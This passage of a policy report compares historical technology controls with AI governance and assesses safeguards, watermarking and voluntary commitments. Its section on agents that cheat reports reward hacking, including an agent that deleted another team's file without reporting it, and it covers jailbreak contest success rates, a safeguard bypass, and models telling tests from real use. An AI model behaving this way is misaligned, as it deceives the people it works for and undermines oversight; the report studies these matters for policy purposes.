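The agreement broke down over the following two decades, as banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption. The government treated encryption products as munitions, and companies could not sell the strongest ones abroad unless they reserved a key for authorised access. Many standards therefore included a deliberately weak option, known as export-grade encryption. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. New legislation and court rulings on free speech weakened the controls, and by 2000 the government had removed most of them.

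Even full compliance by American companies would not have achieved what the NSA wanted. Foreign governments and criminals could still get strong encryption elsewhere, because the methods were public and other countries' companies faced no such rules. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, who were probably the NSA's main concern, obtained it anyway. Meanwhile, American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and ordinary users had weaker protection.

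The weak option also outlived the law, as Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, demonstrated with an attack called Logjam. It targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a common way for a browser and a website to agree on a secret key. They first choose a prime number p and another number g, both public. The browser picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The website picks a secret b and does the same with g^b. Each can then calculate the same key:

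(g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p = g^(ab) mod p

An eavesdropper sees both messages but has to work backwards to find a or b, which becomes much harder as p gets longer. The export-grade version used primes of at most 512 bits to satisfy the export rules.

Modern browsers never request that version. In the Logjam attack, someone positioned between the browser and the website changes the browser's message to request it. A website that still supports the old option replies with a short prime, and a flaw in the protocol leads the browser to accept the reply as normal. The attacker must then find the secret number. Most of that work depends only on the prime, and thousands of websites used the same ones. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week preparing for each of the two most popular primes, after which breaking an individual connection took a median of 70 seconds.

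In March 2015, about 15 years after most of the restrictions had ended, 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains still supported this export-grade option. Logjam was one of three such attacks that researchers published in 2015 and 2016. The conference talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* reported that 16 per cent of browser-trusted servers were still vulnerable to DROWN, another of the three, in 2016.

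Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of controls that depend heavily on stopping the distribution of software or model weights. This applies well to open-weight models, since anyone can copy the file once it is public. It applies less well before release, because nobody can train a frontier model on an ordinary computer, whereas a skilled programmer could write strong encryption on one.

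### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western spyware against dissidents. Britain and France responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (41 at the time) that agree on which goods should require an export licence. In December 2013 the group added controls relating to "intrusion software". The decision surprised the cybersecurity industry, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018).

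The problem lay in the definition of intrusion software. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that the term meant software that avoids detection or defeats protective measures, and that either extracts data or alters a program so that it follows outside instructions. The members controlled the products that operate or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. These controls covered the surveillance toolkits that companies such as Hacking Team sold to governments.

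It also covered much of the work of defending computers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. Even ordinary security products may alter how other programs run. A definition based on what code does could not separate these activities from spyware, because they differ in who uses the code and whether the computer's owner has agreed. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials involved in the drafting never intended to include legitimate research tools.

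The US Commerce Department made matters worse when it proposed its own version in 2015. The proposal had no exception for security research and would have required companies to get licences to export penetration-testing products. Sharing an exploit with a foreign national might have required one too. Security companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected strongly, and the department withdrew the proposal.

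Correcting the international text took longer because Wassenaar members decide by consensus. The United States failed to persuade the others in 2016. In December 2017, the members agreed to exempt work on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, and narrowed one of the controls to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* found that the industry still considered the wording too broad. More recently, Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct updates to the lists, and other members have introduced some controls outside the arrangement.

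Much of the evidence of harm to researchers consists of predictions from people with an interest in lighter rules, and the United States withdrew its version before anyone could measure the effects. The controls also may not have protected dissidents, because an export control requires a licence for a sale rather than banning it. A spyware company could comply fully and still supply a repressive government if its own government approved. The European Union added intrusion software to its control list in 2015, yet revelations about European sales to Middle Eastern dictators continued.

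Better wording would have spared the defenders but would not have solved that problem. In Harris and colleagues' volume, Herbert Lin gives four reasons why there are so few controls on cyber weapons. Computers are everywhere, governments find the weapons too useful to give up, many attacks do too little damage to create a taboo, and people can acquire the necessary skills in too many ways to block them all. All four apply to AI tools that find and exploit software flaws. A law against breaking into a computer without the owner's permission at least avoids the problem of definition, because it depends on what a person does rather than on what the code can do.

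### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are especially common, and many critics reject them. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, but AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. Critics also point out that people disagree about the risks of AI in a way they did not about the bomb after Hiroshima, and that AI develops too quickly for international institutions to keep up.

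*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ significantly, but argues that they don't need to be closely similar for the comparison to be valuable. One benefit is that it provides ready-made concepts. For example, strategists have adapted nuclear deterrence theory into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the attempt.

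The record also includes failures, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed over dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Hatz adds that the plan makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss today, because serious politicians once considered something equally radical. Studying nuclear policies is also useful when it shows that one would not work for AI.

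The review cannot show how often the analogy misleads people, because Hatz included only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. People who write such works presumably find the comparison worthwhile. The benefits on the list are also mainly aids to thinking. They justify studying nuclear history, but anyone who wants to copy a nuclear control still has to show that AI has the feature that control relied on.

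The critics sometimes treat nuclear governance as a single precedent. Most of their objections concern weapons treaties and the IAEA. These objections have less force against the regulation of nuclear power stations, where a national agency oversees the operators, which may be private companies, and they must show that they are keeping risks below set limits.

The most important difference for policy may be how easily AI models can be copied. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run it, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium. Some researchers whom Hatz reviews favour controls on hardware but acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Hardware controls could limit who trains the most capable models, but would do much less about a model already stolen or released.

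### Comparing the cases

Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets. Where AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer prefers genetic engineering to encryption as a model, and would rely more on shared norms and partnerships than on aggressive controls. This makes sense for preventing accidents in laboratories and companies. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because the Asilomar norms on genetic engineering restrained researchers who cared what their colleagues thought, and criminals don't have that motive.

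The last two rows of the table apply the same features to AI.

| Case | Resources needed | Physical assets to control | Agreement on the danger | Main actors | Result or closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Strong | Governments | Ten states acquired weapons, against a forecast of 15 to 25 |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Stockpiles and declared plants | Strong | Governments and industry | Inspectors verified destruction, but Syria largely escaped punishment |
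| Biological weapons | Falling | Pathogens and equipment, spread across many laboratories | Strong on weapons, weaker on research | Governments and laboratories | Without inspections, the Soviet programme stayed hidden for years |
| DNA research in the 1970s | Low | Cell cultures and laboratories | Strong among researchers | Researchers | The voluntary pause held |
| Edited embryos | Low | Embryos and clinics | Weak on the ethics | Researchers and companies | A scientist broke the rules, and others who knew did not stop it |
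| Early internet | High at first, then lower | Network equipment, which governments mostly left alone | Little danger foreseen | Government funders, then companies | Private standards succeeded |
| Encryption | Low | Almost none | Strong for a time, then lost | Government, then companies | Determined users obtained it, and weak versions lasted for decades |
| Intrusion software | Low | Almost none | Strong on spyware, weak on its definition | Governments, criminals and defenders | The controls covered defensive research, and members amended them |
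| Training a frontier model | Very high | Advanced chips and data centres | Partial | Companies | Nuclear material, until the weights leak |
| Misusing an open-weight model | Low | Few | Depends on the harm | Anyone | Encryption |

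## Judging what technical design can achieve

Technical design can reduce a harm without anyone having to identify or punish a wrongdoer. It works best when the developer runs the system on its own servers and can repair it, and worst when people can run a copy themselves or switch to a rival system that lacks the protection.

### How the main measures work

*Filtering training data* means removing material on a dangerous subject before a model learns from it. A developer might run a simple test, such as a keyword search, over billions of documents, and then a more careful test on the ones it flags. This leaves less knowledge of the subject for anyone to extract from the finished model. But the filter may also remove material that students and doctors need, and a user can still supply missing information in the conversation. Filtering is little help against fraudulent emails, which take no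 special knowledge to write.

*Refusal training* comes later, when the developer gives the model examples of requests to decline or rewards it for declining them. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so the model may still answer a harmful request that is worded unusually, and further training can undo the refusals.

*Classifiers* are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. A developer can update one in days without retraining the model. The main difficulty is that dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of dangerous requests while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

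Making a classifier stricter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce these false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

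Attackers can also keep trying. The security start-up Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attempt to get past models' safeguards, and publishes results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4 per cent against the least. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

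1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises that chance. But a company that runs the model itself can notice someone making a hundred attempts and close the account.

*Staged access* gives different people different versions of a system. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, a less capable model answers many of the requests that Fable's safeguards flag. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days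 by default to monitor for misuse.

This arrangement has the advantage of using information a classifier does not have. A question about a software flaw may look the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from somebody planning to attack the hospital, but an application process may distinguish the two. The safeguards also seem to reduce performance only slightly in other fields. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. However, the company has to detect impostors, and an approved organisation may employ someone dishonest or have its account stolen. The arrangement also leaves a private company to decide whose research is beneficial.

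Provenance records and watermarks let people check where a picture, recording or text came from, but they do not stop anyone from making it. Some defences work outside the model. For example, a bank can stop a fraudster who uses a cloned voice, whichever system produced it, by phoning the customer back on a known number before a large transfer.

### Four tests

Four questions help decide whether design should lead:

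1. Is the harm recognisable from the system or its output?
2. Does the builder still control the system when the harm occurs?
3. Does the builder gain from the fix?
4. Can users switch to an unprotected substitute?

The first question matters because a safeguard can only act on what it detects. A fraudulent email may read exactly like a genuine reminder from a bank. Bias in hiring software is also hard to detect, since each rejection may seem reasonable and the bias appears only across thousands of applicants. The employer may have the data to find it, but the model's developer usually doesn't.

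Control over a deployed model matters because safeguards fail and need repair. Fable 5 went offline soon after its launch, when a technique for getting around its safeguards prompted American export controls. It returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Every user got the repair at once because they all used the model through Anthropic's servers.

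Builders have a commercial incentive to adopt fixes that make a product better, but not fixes that make it less profitable. Customers will pay for a coding assistant that doesn't delete their files, but a company may lose revenue if its companion chatbot encourages lonely users to log off. A law or the threat of a lawsuit can give that company a reason to add the feature anyway, and the design can still prevent most of the harm.

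Substitute models are harder to deal with. A safeguard that drives a fraudster to another model may still help if that model is much less capable or takes real skill to use, but otherwise it protects nobody. Substitution matters less for accidents, because people who don't want the harm have no reason to look for a system that causes it.

| Harm | Recognisable? | Builder in control? | Builder gains? | Unprotected substitute? |
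|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted agent cheats on a customer's task | Often, by checking the work | Yes | Yes | Available, but few customers want it |
| A hosted chatbot writes a fraudulent email | Rarely | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Someone passes off a generated picture as a photograph | Only if it carries a mark | Only while the picture is being made | Sometimes | Yes |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Depends on the use | No | A little | Yes |

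### Agents that cheat

The first row of the table is a good case for technical design. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a program or tidying a file store. Agents sometimes cheat by passing the check for task completion without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

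In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, which Faisal reports as 62.8 per cent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 per cent.

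A gap of nearly eighty to one means that frequent cheating is avoidable in current AI. Customers and regulators could reasonably ask other developers to match the lowest rates. But the results do not show what the better developers did differently, and the spread among Google's own models suggests that the company's general attitude to safety does not fully explain its results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a low rate in a test may not carry over.

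A low rate of cheating by one agent does not guarantee a low rate in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Of the agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated themselves. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

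The cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. These results suggest a fairly simple design change, keeping rejected work out of the shared record. They also suggest that buyers should ask for tests of whole teams of agents before relying on a figure for a single agent.

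### Open-weight models

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, fails the second and fourth tests. Its developer cannot see how people use their copies, close an account, or force anyone to install a fix. Users can leave out the classifiers and undo the refusal training. Even if one developer found a way to make refusals permanent, users could download a different model.

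Filtering training data is the most promising exception, because a user cannot retrieve knowledge that a model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of ability in other subjects, and they resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. But they could still use the information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of knowledge, because a model that can write and repair software will have much of what it needs to attack software.

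For other safeguards, the important decision is whether to release the weights. A developer can first offer a model through its own servers, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights later if the misuse looks manageable. This is a form of staged access, but the last stage is irreversible. Withholding the weights has drawbacks too. Open models let outside researchers study how a system works, and let a hospital use AI without sending patients' records to another company. The added danger of a release may also be small if the model is no better than those people can already download.

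### Watermarking

Watermarking can work technically and still leave much of the harm in place. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes several ways of marking an image. The simplest is to write "made with AI" in the file's metadata, the text stored alongside the pixels. Anyone can delete metadata, and social media platforms often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

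A cryptographic signature makes the metadata harder to forge. The best-known system comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software signs a record of where the image came from, and anyone can check whether the record is genuine. But deleting the record leaves a file that looks the same as a photograph from a camera that never signed anything.

An invisible watermark is in the pixels themselves. One method changes the last binary digit of selected pixel values, so that a brightness of 142 might become 143. No viewer will notice the change, but a detector that checks the right pixels can read the watermark. Compressing the picture may destroy the watermark, so a more robust method hides it in the broader patterns that compression preserves. Diffusion image generators, which refine random noise into a picture, allow a third method. The developer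 puts a pattern in the starting noise, and a detector works backwards from the picture to look for it.

*Fingerprinting* leaves the image unchanged. The company calculates a short code from the image's content and stores that code in a database. If the image later loses its metadata, people can still find its origin by matching the code, provided the company kept the record and lets them search it.

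Text has no pixels, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues used a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, and made the model favour green words. Ordinary text would be about half green if the lists are equal in size. For a text of T words, G of them green, the detector calculates

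z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 words are green, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in 100 million texts. If someone rewrites the passage and the count falls to 110, z drops to 1.4, which ordinary text often reaches. Short texts are also difficult, because 14 green words out of 20 is the same proportion as 140 out of 200 but gives a z of only 1.8.

Watermarking has nevertheless moved from research into products. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models, and experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

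#### Adoption before the law required it

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the European Union's requirement to mark AI-generated images took effect. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They searched the files, the documentation and any public code for marks. Nineteen of the 50 systems (38 per cent) used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Six relied on metadata alone. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a company can use a private watermark that outsiders cannot detect.

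| Type of image generator | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 8 of 10 |
| Apps that disclose using another company's model | 6 of 15 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 2 of 10 |
| Apps that do not disclose the model behind them | 3 of 15 |

The pattern fits the third test. Many of the companies that marked their images also run social networks, search engines or media platforms, and they benefit from recognising synthetic pictures. They may also want to keep those pictures out of their training data, since training on AI output can make models worse. Small apps gain less from marking their images. Visible labels were even rarer. Nine systems used them, and five of those let users remove the label, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

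Watermarks were also lost when one company built on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make popular open models, both provide watermarking software, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in the output of many apps built on those models. App makers currently have to make an effort to add a mark. If the model developers built a robust one into the generation process, it would be present unless an app maker made an effort to remove it.

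#### Where marking is compulsory

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format. The duty began for new systems on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to another law firm, Cobalt. Open-source systems are not exempt. But the duty falls on whoever provides the finished system, so the maker of a small app may have to add a mark that the model's developer could have added more easily.

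California's AI Transparency Act deals with that problem more directly. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. They must also require licensees to keep the marking capability, and revoke the licence of any that remove it. A 2025 amendment set the starting date as August 2, 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027.

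China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover platforms and users as well as providers. Providers must put hidden labels in metadata and visible ones on content that could mislead the public. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears synthetic. The rules also forbid malicious removal of labels. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

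These laws give companies a reason to mark their output, which fixes the failure on the third test. Suppose half the pictures on a website are synthetic and 38 per cent of those carry a mark. An unmarked picture still has a 38 per cent chance of being synthetic. If 90 per cent carried a mark, the chance would fall to 9 per cent, which is a real improvement for someone looking through ordinary pictures. The lower figure would be much less reassuring for a picture that somebody had a motive to fake, because a careful deceiver would use a generator that adds no mark or remove the mark afterwards. People could even become easier to deceive if they learned to treat unmarked pictures as genuine.

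A mark also does not help when the harm does not depend on deception. A fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake. The EU addresses this harm with a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, the day the grace period for marking ended, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

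### Defence and adaptation

Defences outside the model don't need to pass the second and fourth tests, because they work whichever system an attacker uses and whoever controls it. They are therefore especially valuable against open-weight models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting AI will become less feasible as more developers gain the same capabilities, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

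Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For fraud with cloned voices, a government could avoid some attempts by prosecuting offenders, banks could defend customers by calling them back, and a compensation fund could repay victims. Only the bank callbacks are technical design, so adaptation also needs law and public money. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself.

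Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related case in *My techno-optimism* (2023), arguing that society should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, including secure software, protection against airborne disease, and tools that help people judge disputed information. The essay draws an analogy with Switzerland, whose mountains helped it resist larger powers without threatening them. Good defences do not require a central authority to decide who may use AI. They would also protect people against dangers unrelated to AI, such as natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if the predictions about AI proved wrong.

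Defensive measures can be hard to fund. The owner of a building pays the whole cost of better ventilation, but much of the benefit goes to people whom its visitors would otherwise have infected. Owners will therefore spend too little unless a government subsidises or requires the improvement. Some defensive tools, such as those for penetration testing, can also be used for attacks. Defensive tools also do little against some harms. For example, a job applicant cannot install anything that prevents an employer's software from rejecting them unfairly.

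Defence can also be slow. Many websites still supported export-grade encryption about 15 years after most of the export rules had ended, even though replacing it would have cost far less than refitting buildings. Staged access can let defenders use a new model before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic did this with cybersecurity teams and infrastructure providers when it launched Mythos 5. How much this helps depends on whether defenders can repair their systems before an equally capable model becomes available without safeguards.

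## Judging whether voluntary practice will hold

Many of the safeguards AI developers use began as voluntary practices, which a company can usually drop as freely as it adopted them. Promises tend to last where keeping them is good business anyway, as with internet standards. Where caution costs money, promises last only if outsiders can see a breach and someone can punish it. A trade association can expel members, and a government can threaten to pass a law.

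### The cost of being careful alone

Suppose six AI companies share a reputation, so that a bad accident at one frightens customers away from all of them. Each company that takes a precaution spends $50 million and saves the industry $120 million in expected lost business, or $20 million for each company. A company that takes the precaution alone loses $30 million. If all six take it, each spends $50 million, gains $120 million and ends up $70 million ahead. But a company that skips the precaution while the other five take it ends up $100 million ahead.

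This is a collective-action problem. If n companies share a benefit b equally, and the precaution costs each of them c, they would all gain from a common rule but each would rather not follow it whenever

b/n < c < b

The problem shrinks if one company would bear most of the damage to the industry's reputation. In this example, a company that bore more than 42 per cent of the industry's losses would take the precaution whatever the others did.

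An association can also punish members who skip the precaution, but the punishment has to cost them more than $30 million on average. If the association catches one breach in three, the penalty must exceed $90 million, and if nobody checks, no penalty is large enough. Expulsion may cost a company far less than the penalty required. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

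*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two further difficulties. One is adverse selection, in which badly run companies join a scheme to look respectable. The other is moral hazard, in which members adopt the rules on paper but skip the expensive work because nobody can see the difference.

Even a perfectly disciplined group of companies would only partly protect the public, because the $120 million includes only the companies' own losses. If accidents also cost other people $1 billion, the companies would have no financial reason to count that loss, and they would reject a precaution costing them $130 million each.

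### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to solve this problem after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones. In 1989 the main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

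The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, which specified activities rather than results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

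*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. Some scholars expected the programme to work through embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good methods, while others expected companies to use membership as cover. King and Lenox could compare the two predictions because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

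Raw totals would have been misleading, because chemicals differ in toxicity and large factories emit more. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the inverse of the smallest spill that requires emergency action. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a factory of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit that year:

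relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A company's score was an average across its factories, with larger factories given more weight. A falling score meant the company was improving faster than its competitors.

The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their sectors. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time. The effect of membership was still negative, but no longer statistically significant. This test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

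Other reasons for caution are that members may have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier, and that they may have done better at things the data did not cover, such as preventing accidents. The most useful lesson for AI is to measure participants against non-participants. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so without non-members for comparison, the association could have pointed to its members' falling emissions and claimed success.

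#### Conditions that help

American nuclear power companies had more success with their association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite earlier research crediting it with a large reduction in the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation limited competition among them, so being cautious put a company at less of a disadvantage. It also had the backing of a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

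King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason to protect a member or harm a rival, but they need information. In the chemical industry, they had it only because the law required companies to publish it. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The more successful ones often also use third parties to check compliance and provide a forum for revising the rules. This advice comes from comparing a limited number of schemes that differ in many ways, so it cannot show how much each condition contributes.

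The chemical industry eventually moved in this direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by noting that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme included third-party verification. That change took more than a decade, in an industry whose products and hazards were fairly stable.

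### The 2023 White House commitments

AI companies made their first major promises to a government in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The government created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

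Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to fill that gap. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for published evidence on each indicator and gave one point if it was sufficient and none if not. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

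The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 earned no points. Some of the 11 do little model development and have few weights to protect, which suggests that the government should not have asked every company for the same things. For the others, a low score is more worrying because stolen weights cannot be recovered.

However, these scores measure public disclosure. A company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret, perhaps for good reason, while another could score well by describing a safety team at length even if it ignored the team's advice. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish information. Wang and colleagues also used only what companies had released by December 31, 2024, so their results don't cover conduct since then.

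The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Membership may have helped, but these are also large companies with a lot of reputation to lose and plenty of staff to write documents. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, since a company can easily promise what it already planned to do.

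### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise than the White House commitments, which some of them had also signed. They agreed that before a summit in Paris the following February, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

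Anyone can check whether a company has a framework, and the second *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework, and companies can rewrite their frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

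Both changes fit the example of the six companies. A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing and may not make the world much safer if its competitors continue, so it is reasonable for a company to make some promises conditional on what others do. But if every company's caution depends on its rivals' caution, one careless developer can weaken everyone's safeguards. A revision can also be an improvement, because early frameworks relied on guesses about tests and safeguards that nobody had yet tried. An outsider should check the reason a company gives for a change and whether it announced the change before or after its old rule would have applied.

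### Federal testing under the June 2026 order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to let the federal government test their models early. The order gave officials 60 days to prepare classified tests of models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

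Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and developers can then choose partners to get the model early, so that operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can repair their systems. The 30-day limit was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

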